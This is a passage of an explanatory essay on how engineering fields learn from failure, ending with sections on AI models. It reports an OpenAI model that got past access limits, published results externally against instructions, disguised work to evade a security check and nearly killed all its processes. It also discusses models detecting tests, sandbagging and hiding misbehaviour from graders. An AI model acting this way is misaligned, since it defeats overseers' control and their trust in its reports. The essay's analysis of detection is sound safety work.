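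At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus. The November repair could not have prevented this, because the worker made the mistake. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem.

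On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the reported cases had happened after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This proves the problem continued, but the repair may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while Waymo had driven for almost a year since the repair, with a much larger fleet. If the rate had stayed the same, around nine in ten cases would have come after the repair. "Most" could therefore mean that the rate had fallen a lot or hardly at all.

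### Off the freeways

Later that November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

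Waymo issued two recalls, one for a fault involving closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of its cars, though another report gives 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no crashes or injuries and that it was still working on a repair.

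Waymo's crash comparisons could not have revealed the freeway fault, because they exclude freeways. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how a car will handle roadworks at 65 miles an hour. California acted on the warning by taking the cars off freeways before anyone had died there, while letting them continue on the streets where their record was good. After the first 737 MAX crash, by contrast, the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

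## What changes when failures come from an opponent who adapts?

An *adaptive opponent* is a person or system that observes a defence and changes its behaviour to defeat it, like a burglar who finds a new lock on the front door and tries the windows. Wind doesn't change in response to a bridge's design, so once engineers had learned to prevent flutter, the remedy kept working. Similarly, the roadworks that confused Waymo's cars won't change in response to the company's next software release.

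Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), used two imaginary computers to compare accidental failures with those caused by an enemy. Murphy's computer goes wrong by accident, as in Murphy's law. An enemy controls Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Accidents often happen where they do no harm, but an enemy chooses the place where a failure will do the most damage. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the enemy will do this repeatedly.

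### A toy model

Suppose a system has ten weaknesses and accidents trigger each one equally often. Repairing nine prevents 90% of accidental failures. But an opponent who knows about the tenth can use it every time, so the nine repairs don't protect against that opponent.

Usually the opponent has to search. Suppose that each check of a possible weak point costs the same, and that the opponent checks all ten in random order until one gives way. If *k* weaknesses remain, the average number of checks is:

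(10 + 1) / (*k* + 1)

| Weaknesses repaired | Accidental failures remaining | Average checks before the opponent gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 20% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0% | Never gets in |

An attack is worthwhile only if the prize justifies the effort of finding a flaw. Nine repairs would deter a thief who would make at most three checks for the prize, but not a foreign government willing to make a thousand.

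An opponent also changes how much each repair helps. In IBM's software, the first few repairs prevented most of the accidental failures, but the first five barely slow an opponent's search for flaws, which ends only when the last flaw is repaired.

Opponents can also share what they find. One of Britain's largest banks stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the cash card, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. He then taught other criminals the trick, so they didn't have to find the flaw themselves.

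Most real attackers do not search very hard for weaknesses. Anderson and Needham report that surveys of banks and electricity meters found most security failures came from people exploiting simple blunders. Fixing the obvious weaknesses therefore stops a lot of crime, even if it would not stop a determined expert.

A long record without an attack is much weaker evidence of safety than a long record without an accident. In 1978 Needham and a colleague published a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity. Its core was only three messages, yet it took seventeen years for another researcher to notice that an impostor could defeat it by passing messages between two honest users. A beginner can use a similar trick to beat a grandmaster at postal chess, by playing two grandmasters at once and sending each one's moves to the other.

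Engineers can test software and use the time it runs without failing to put an upper limit on its failure rate, as long as that rate stays constant. An opponent breaks this assumption, because the rate of successful attacks can be zero for seventeen years and then jump on the day somebody finds the flaw.

### Hijackers who did not want to land

Most hijackers of the 1960s and 1970s wanted a flight to Cuba, money or the release of prisoners. US airlines began screening all passengers in 1973, and hijackings of American aircraft fell from more than twenty in 1972 to almost none the next year. In case someone still got through, the FAA taught crews to cooperate, land the aircraft and leave the rest to negotiators. The advice was sensible and drew on many past hijackings.

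The advice assumed that hijackers wanted to live. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men seized four airliners and flew three of them into buildings. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Earlier hijackings had provided good evidence about the people who carried them out, but little evidence about opponents with a different aim.

Passengers on the fourth aircraft hijacked on September 11, 2001 learned by phone what had happened to the others. They fought back about 70 minutes after the first crash, and the aircraft crashed in a Pennsylvania field, killing everyone on board but missing its target. The official fix took longer, as airlines had until April 2003 to fit strong, locked cockpit doors.

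Later attackers changed their methods. They hid explosives in a shoe in December 2001, planned to use liquid explosives in 2006, and hid explosives in underwear in 2009 and in air cargo in 2010. Officials added restrictions or checks after each plot. None of these plots brought down an aircraft, and no hijacker has taken over an American airliner since 2001. The defences probably helped by forcing attackers to use less reliable methods, though nobody can count the people who decided not to try.

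The stronger doors also helped an opponent their designers did not have in mind. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

### Does finding security flaws help?

Accidental software faults become rarer as programmers repair them, but it is harder to tell whether the same is true of *vulnerabilities*, the flaws that attackers can use. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities so that developers can issue repairs, called patches, before criminals find them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that this search made anyone safer.

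Announcing a patch tells criminals about the flaw, and many users install patches late. If the researcher stays silent, those attacks never happen unless criminals discover the flaw themselves. In that case they exploit it secretly for a while, and the public attacks follow once the secret gets out. So announcing the flaw reduces the expected number of attacks only if:

*p* × (secret attacks + public attacks) > public attacks

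Here *p* is the chance that criminals would have found the flaw. If the flaw would lead to 20 secret attacks and 100 public ones, *p* must be more than 100/120, or 83%. If faster patching by users cut the public attacks to 20, *p* would need to be more than 50%.

Rescorla thought *p* was usually small. The available data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a program at a constant rate, which would mean that years of searching had hardly reduced the number left. In that case, two people would rarely find the same flaw. A programmer objected on a mailing list that different people often do find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question.

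Better data came from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 had been there from the start of the study. Researchers reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, so the supply seemed to be shrinking, but slowly. Half of the original flaws that researchers found had lasted at least 2.6 years. Design stability helped shrink the supply, because at least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

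Nobody recorded how much effort went into the search, so the fall might also mean that fewer people were looking. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both. But new code was not consistently safer than old code, so programmers had removed many old mistakes without reliably learning to avoid new ones.

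In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. The flaw had been there for nearly all of the period each study covered. The falling number of reports had measured what people could find with their tools, and this better tool found a flaw they had missed.

### AI makes searching cheaper

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Within weeks they found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

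In the toy model, the attacker's search takes 5.5 checks on average, so a prize worth the effort of three checks does not justify it. If AI reduces each check to a tenth of the effort, the same prize is worth 30 checks and the attack becomes worthwhile. Defenders can use the same tools to find the tenth weakness first, but they must also repair it and persuade people to install the patch.

Repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the developers of open-source software, and they had patched 75. Some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Schneier's blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the small number of patches suspicious and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had already addressed part of this objection, saying that most developers were still early in the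 customary 90 days for making a repair and that it had probably missed some patches. But it agreed that developers were overloaded. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes the same problem among Linux maintainers.

AI has also weakened Rescorla's case for silence. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes receiving many accurate reports, including duplicates from people who had run the same tools. If two honest researchers can find the same flaw this way, a criminal with a similar tool probably can too. That raises *p* and makes a quick public repair more worthwhile. Rescorla had allowed for this by excluding automatic searches from the original argument.

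The figures for 2026 do not yet show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. This mainly shows that people are finding more flaws. The number that attackers exploited matters more. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google report that this number had almost doubled, though it might have grown even faster without the patches.

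### Bacteria adapt without a plan

A defence can become less effective even if nobody is trying to defeat it. A few bacteria in a large population may happen to resist an antibiotic. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply. At one London hospital, about one in seven staphylococcus infections resisted penicillin in 1946, and more than half did by 1948. Doctors began to use methicillin against these strains around 1960, and some bacteria resisted it within two years.

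Investigators get more chances to find a fault in an aircraft as flights accumulate, and the repair works just as well after a million flights as after ten. But bacteria are more likely to become resistant to an antibiotic the more it is used, so doctors try to save some drugs for patients who have no alternative.

Bacteria cannot plan, however, and doctors can take advantage of this by giving two drugs together. Suppose that one bacterium in 10 million resists each drug, and that a patient carries a billion bacteria. About 100 of them will resist the first drug and about 100 the second. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, the expected number that resist both is:

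10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵

Only about one patient in 100,000 would carry such a bacterium. This is why doctors have combined drugs against tuberculosis since about 1950. Two layers of defence give less protection against a person, who can study both and plan a way past them.

### Which kind are AI failures?

Many AI failures are accidents. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is not looking for questions that its developers forgot to test.

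Misuse is adversarial because when a model refuses one request, the user can try another. Researchers have defeated many published defences that had seemed strong by adapting their attacks to each one. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (early 2026), Barak still listed resistance to such attacks as an unsolved problem.

People disagree about whether a model can itself act as an opponent. To do so, it would have to recognise that it may be under test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result.

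A model can show evaluation awareness without behaving any differently in tests. Researchers also need to compare how often it suspects a test during tests and during ordinary use. If a model raised the possibility of a test in 96% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, it could tell them apart well. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, it would mostly be guessing, and if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, it would also behave well in most real work.

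A model could also act as an opponent by doing worse work than it can and hiding this, which is called *covert underperformance*. Even if the model had no secret plan to seize power, anyone relying on its work would face the same practical problem as with a human opponent, because the failure would be hard to see.

Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that researchers did not see very significant scheming or collusion in models, and called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. This meant developers could use some models to monitor others. Barak warned that if models started to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

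Leike's account of Claude Opus 4.5 in *Alignment is not solved* also suggests that good behaviour in tests can be genuine. After Anthropic removed a dataset that encouraged the model to recognise tests, the finished model recognised them less and misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only for the testers, it should have behaved worse once it noticed fewer tests. However, many other training decisions also shaped the finished model, so the result does not show that removing the dataset improved its behaviour. Leike also says that he cannot speak for other companies' models.

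### Repaired or only hidden?

Developers can train a model only on the failures they notice:

visible failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures noticed

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks and graders notice half of these cases, so the visible rate is 10%. After training, the visible rate drops to 1%. The developers couldn't tell from that rate alone whether the model now misbehaves in 2% of tasks, with graders still noticing half, or still misbehaves in 20%, with graders noticing only one case in 20.

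Training rewards both outcomes equally, so the result depends partly on which is easier for the model to learn. The model does not need to intend to deceive anyone. If graders keep missing one kind of misbehaviour, it survives training, just as bacteria that an antibiotic doesn't reach survive treatment.

Car regulators have already faced a product that behaved differently when it was being tested. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and clean their exhaust more thoroughly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept doing well in more laboratory tests of the same kind. Researchers exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

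For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a measure of misbehaviour that was not used in training. If misbehaviour has really fallen from 20% to 2%, this measure should also fall by about 90%. If the model has only become better at hiding misbehaviour, the measure should stay near its old level, unless the same ways of hiding work against it too. Developers have to keep the measure out of training because a model trained to satisfy it could learn to evade it as well.

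Researchers can also make a model less likely to classify a task as a test, either by making the test more realistic or by weakening the internal activity that accompanies that classification. They then repeat the same tasks. If misbehaviour returns, the training had partly hidden it. If misbehaviour stays rare, that is evidence that the training fixed the problem, provided the researchers have checked that the model became less likely to classify the tasks as tests and that its other abilities are undamaged.

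Researchers could look for covert underperformance by giving a model equally hard coding problems under two descriptions, such as safety research and ordinary product work. If the model did much worse on only one, a general suspicion of being tested couldn't easily explain the gap, because it should affect both about equally. But this method can reveal only differences that researchers think to look for.

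## Which conditions let a field learn from its failures?

A field learns from failure more easily when the hazard does not adapt, because repairs last longer against wind or rust than against an opponent who looks for a way around them. The histories of boilers, bridges, aircraft and the other fields suggest six more conditions. For each condition, this section gives evidence that would show it was missing.

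- *Failures are survivable.* This is missing if one plausible accident could leave nobody able to correct the design.
- *People notice failures and can explain them.* This is missing if a failure keeps returning after repairs, as the Therac-25's overdoses did.
- *The next design resembles the last.* This is missing if the old version's record is a poor guide to the new one, as with the 737 MAX.
- *Exposure is large but grows no faster than fixes.* This is missing if there is too little use to reveal the faults, or if use grows so fast that failures keep multiplying.
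- *Someone can halt use and compel changes.* This is missing if people recognise a danger but cannot take it out of service, like Britain's boiler inspectors.
- *Lessons cross company lines.* This is missing if one company has an accident that another already knew how to prevent.
- *The hazard does not adapt.* This is missing if a repair stops working although nobody has changed the system.

The exposure condition is that the failure rate must fall fast enough to keep the number of failures from rising as use grows. If use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the rate must fall by at least *g* / (1 + *g*) a year. That is about 4.8% a year if use grows by 5% a year, and 50% a year if use doubles every year.

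| Field | Survivable | Noticed and explained | Similar next design | Exposure | Power to halt and compel | Shared lessons | Hazard does not adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes: local damage | Partly: causes long disputed | Yes: standard riverboat type | Partly: traffic outgrew early fixes | Partly: weak before 1852 | Partly: few read the research | Yes: heat and rust |
| Bridges | Yes: one bridge at a time | Mostly: wreckage remains | No: large ones nearly unique | No: few large bridges | Partly: owners could skip checks | Mostly: public inquiries | Yes: wind and load |
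| Buildings | Yes: cities rebuild | Yes: damage surveys | Mostly: common methods | Partly: earthquakes are rare | Partly: old buildings often exempt | Yes: shared codes | Yes: fire and shaking |
| Airliners | Yes: fleet continues | Yes: flight recorders | Mostly: long-lived types | Yes: millions of flights | Yes: regulators ground fleets | Mostly: some data stay separate | Mostly: except attackers |
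| Cars | Yes: small crashes | Yes: national statistics | Yes: gradual changes | Yes: trillions of miles | Yes: but slow | Yes: public crash data | Mostly: some drivers compensate |
| Software | Usually: not in medical machines | Partly: rare faults stay hidden | Partly: small edits matter | Yes: many identical copies | Partly: users delay patches | Partly: many reviews stay private | No: attackers search for flaws |
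| Self-driving fleets | Yes: cars can stop | Partly: networks are opaque | Partly: frequent retraining | Partly: too few miles for deaths | Yes: states suspend permits | Partly: little published data | Mostly: ordinary traffic |

These scores are judgements. Airliners come closest to meeting every condition. Large bridges score poorly on two, yet engineers still learned to prevent flutter in them. So either some conditions are unnecessary or something else can substitute for them.

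### The fields that people cite less often

All the fields in the table are still in use, and people cite aviation and bridges partly because they became safe. A dangerous technology that people abandoned has no modern safety record to cite. Suppose ten technologies met all seven conditions, but only five became safe and people abandoned the other five. Someone who studied only the five survivors would find all seven conditions in each and might conclude that the conditions guarantee safety, even though they were enough in only half the cases.

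Before the First World War, a German company carried thousands of paying passengers by airship without killing any of them. But in October 1930 Britain's R101 crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, and Britain gave up airships. In May 1937 the German *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. The remedy for the fire risk was well known. Airships could use helium, which does not burn, instead of hydrogen, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell it to Nazi Germany.

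Airships lacked exposure and design stability. Companies and governments built the largest ones one or two at a time, so a crash could destroy half the fleet, and its lessons might apply to a design that nobody would build again. By 1939 aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic, so there was little reason to pay for more airships. Society easily withstood every airship crash, but the industry that would have used the lessons died out.

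NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and all seven crew members died on two of them. Both disasters followed warnings. Hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets on several flights before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many launches before a piece made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing in January 2003. Every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who investigated the *Challenger* disaster, called this the "normalization of deviance", as Kroll, Smart and colleagues recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026).

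The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. Managers overruled them. The flights with damaged O-rings had taken off in both warm and cold weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The official inquiry then added the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones is:

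7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. The managers had looked only at the flights where something went wrong, which is the reverse of the mistake people make with aviation.

The Shuttle had a fairly stable design and a single operator, so sharing lessons between companies was not the main difficulty. But it flew too few times for its record to show how risky it was. By the zero-failure bound, the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* could rule out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8, while some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The people who could halt the flights were also responsible for keeping to the schedule. NASA did learn a narrow lesson from *Challenger*: it redesigned the booster joints, and they caused no loss in the remaining 110 flights.

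Nuclear engineers have had few severe accidents to study, and those were extremely costly. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) melted the cores of five reactors. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about one core has melted per 4,000 reactor-years. In 1975 a US government study calculated the risk of a meltdown in American designs at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Confirming with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would take 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or nearly 140 years with today's 440 or so reactors.

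Reactor designs also changed too quickly. In the 1960s American utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run. Companies were also poor at sharing lessons at first. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island, who had not heard about this, made the same mistake with their reactor at nearly full power.

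American utilities then set up an organisation to share such reports. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Nuclear operators clearly learned from frequent small failures, but there have been too few meltdowns to measure how much this reduced the risk of one.

### Do organisations learn from their own accidents?

Several researchers have tested statistically whether an organisation has fewer failures after it has experienced some. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's recent causes had been:

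H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The regression controlled for each airline's size, age, profits and number of previous events.

Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.1. The number of earlier events mattered much less, and each additional one was associated with a drop of only 0.04. Repeated errors of one type did not make that type rarer, except in accidents with a single cause.

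An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to refit covers on two engines. When the airline compared these accidents, it found that pressure to leave on time had contributed to both.

Variety may not have caused the improvement, because investigators may find more causes at airlines that keep good records. The effect was absent at the largest carriers, whose rates seemed to fall with the whole industry's experience instead. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse alone, so the results mostly concern lesser events.

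The effect is larger in coal mines, but it does not last. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) covers American mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample contained 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to Madsen's university, BYU. A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but the benefit was gone after about five years. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by 7% for a year. A fatal accident at one mine lowered the risk at others by only 2.5 to 3%.

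Madsen suggested that the lessons of an accident fade at a mine because its workers leave. About 37% left each year, so if everyone was equally likely to go, only about a tenth of those present at an accident would remain after five years (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). The data could not show whether this was the reason, or whether anyone had learned anything about the cause of the accident. Frightened miners may have simply followed the existing rules more carefully for a while.

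The 85% figure may also depend on very few accidents. Madsen estimated that the average mine has one fatal accident in 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have only seven or eight more fatal accidents in the following two years, and an 85% cut would leave about one. The real numbers were probably higher, since large mines have more workers at risk, but second accidents must still have been uncommon.

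*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how past failures and successes affected organisations' later rocket launches. It covered more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes brought little improvement. The study estimates that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures but only 34% of what they learned from successes.

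### Learning that appears in random numbers

The method behind many of these results has a serious flaw, because it can show learning where there was none. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task with a constant 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of past successes and failures, and the result was that failures appeared to make later failures less likely.

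This happens because, between one failure and the next, the count of failures stays fixed while the count of successes climbs, and the stretch always ends in a failure. The regression therefore associates a high count of successes with danger. To fit the data as a whole, it has to give past failures the opposite effect, so they appear to reduce the danger. The usual test of significance is also unreliable, because running totals drift in a way the test does not allow for.

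Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants, in which about 1% of patients died within a day. The usual regression showed strong learning from these deaths, but the effect was twice as large when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They then used a test less prone to this error, checking across 111,599 operations whether a death changed the risk for the next patient at the same hospital. That risk was, if anything, higher. This test would miss slow learning, such as a new surgical technique that takes years to develop.

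The critics list both the launch study and the airline study among those with similar methods, though they did not reanalyse either. The objection damages the launch study more, because its main result compares counts of successes and failures, whereas the finding that airlines benefit from failures with varied causes does not come directly from such a comparison. The journal that published the criticism gave it a best-paper award in 2026, and the award committee wrote that case studies are more informative than these large samples without the proposed corrections (Strategy Science (2026)).

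Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for organisations learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Even if those studies are sound, it is much less certain whether organisations also learn when failures are common and hard to explain.

### Why near misses can make people bolder

If severe accidents are rare, near misses should give a field more to learn from. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. Students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

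In further experiments, participants who read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses before making a risky decision chose the riskier option more often than those who had not read it. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice could be reasonable if the near misses were evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

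The experiments used imaginary projects, and people deciding alone may behave differently from an organisation with safety staff. But NASA behaved similarly to the people in the experiments. A few months before *Columbia*'s last flight, foam broke off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster. NASA counted the mission as a success and hardly investigated, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After *Columbia* was lost, a major inquiry recommended 29 changes.

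The safer airlines become, the more they need to learn from near misses. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that a falling accident rate leaves the industry with less to learn from, and recommends that airlines study ordinary flights as well. Without data from near misses and ordinary flights, a field that meets the exposure condition can gradually stop meeting it as accidents become rarer.

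### Perrow's argument that some accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people cannot make some systems safe by learning from accidents, because those systems are both complex and tightly coupled, as a nuclear plant is. He called a system *complex* if its parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see, and *tightly coupled* if trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people usually have time to fix a problem in one department before it affects the others.

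Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A valve there stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light going out meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument appeared to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Together, these small problems melted half the core.

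A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million sets of three. Engineers cannot test them all, and the combination that causes one accident will probably never occur again. On this view, fixing what caused the last accident does little to prevent the next, and every added safety device is another part that can fail or mislead the operators.

Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They found that staff trained constantly and checked one another's work, and that leaders let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) contrasts *high-reliability theory*, which came from this research, with Perrow's belief that accidents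 are inevitable.

The reply also has a selection problem, because these researchers chose organisations with good records. Others with the same habits might have had worse luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked instead at near misses in America's control of its nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the signal for war to sound instead, and pilots headed for the runway in aircraft carrying nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found, as Haunschild and Sullivan note, that the military kept some dangerous practices that the crisis had exposed.

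Much of the disagreement is about how often accidents happen, which the word "inevitable" doesn't specify. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance each year is inevitable given enough time. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet flying became far safer. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, Perrow later suggested that the aviation industry's low number of serious accidents might be partly due to how well it spreads information about errors.

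Many disasters also had causes that somebody already knew about. Kroll and colleagues blame accidents such as *Challenger* and Fukushima on organisations that did not act on known hazards, rather than on unforeseeable interactions. Three Mile Island seems to fit this pattern, since warning other operators about the earlier near miss at Davis-Besse might have prevented the meltdown.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, accepts that some accidents are unavoidable but gives a different reason. Engineers' tests and theories rest on assumptions, some of which will turn out to be wrong. Downer's example is the Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Such accidents are most likely in very new designs, but they can teach engineers a lot, because the same wrong assumption may affect many other aircraft.

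Perrow's argument is strongest for systems with little operating experience, because their operators have seen too few dangerous combinations of failures to find what they have in common. People can learn from an accident even if the exact combination never recurs. One airline, for example, blamed two otherwise unrelated accidents on pressure to leave on time.

### What can replace a missing condition?

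Theory can make up for a lack of exposure or design stability. Every long bridge is different, but the same equations describe flutter on all of them. Theory also tells engineers how to test a small model in place of the real structure. In a wind tunnel they match the ratio:

*U* / (*f* × *B*)

*U* is the wind speed, *f* is how many times a second the deck twists, and *B* is its width. If a model is one-fiftieth as wide as the bridge and twists ten times as often, it should start to flutter at one-fifth of the wind speed at which the bridge would.

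A scale model can make an unsafe design look safe if it matches the full-size structure in the wrong quantity. If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight increases eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. The larger beam may collapse even if the small one would stand for a century.

A safety margin can partly make up for not knowing why something failed, as it did after the Tay Bridge disaster. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The Complexity of Failure*, doubt that investigators of a complex accident can arrive at a single "true story". Investigators may not need one if they can find a change that prevents similar accidents. But a margin helps only against dangers that extra strength can resist, and somebody still has to notice the problem.

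Insurers and careful owners can partly substitute for a regulator, as they did for British boilers, but boiler deaths in Britain rose for decades first. A shared code can pass lessons between companies that have no contact with each other. A mathematical proof can permanently rule out one kind of attack by an adaptive opponent, if the specification covers everything the opponent can do. Without such a proof, defenders have to keep making repairs.

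A field can't learn from a failure that leaves no one to correct the design, but engineers can sometimes make such a failure survivable in advance. At Three Mile Island, a thick concrete building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material inside, so people could study the meltdown afterward. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building. To design a building like Three Mile Island's, engineers had to work out what a meltdown might do before they had seen one in a large power plant.

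## Do the conditions for learning from failure hold for AI models?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the best example so far of an AI company going through the whole cycle of failure and repair. It describes a model that could work on one problem for hours or days, which a limited number of staff used under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. It once got past the limits on outside access and published a result on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to report only inside the company. Another time it disguised part of its work to get past a security check.

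OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something forbidden. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

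This is good evidence that a developer can notice a new kind of failure, find at least part of the cause and change the system before more people use it. But it is weak evidence about how safe the model became, because OpenAI does not give the number of sessions or the rate of misbehaviour before and after, and nobody outside the company checked the result. If staff had run 1,000 long sessions after the repair without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 by the zero-failure bound, even if the monitor missed nothing.

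One of the low-severity cases looks like a near miss. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The damage might have been small anyway. But if OpenAI graded the case by its outcome, it made the same mistake as the NASA staff who rated a lucky escape about as highly as a success.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

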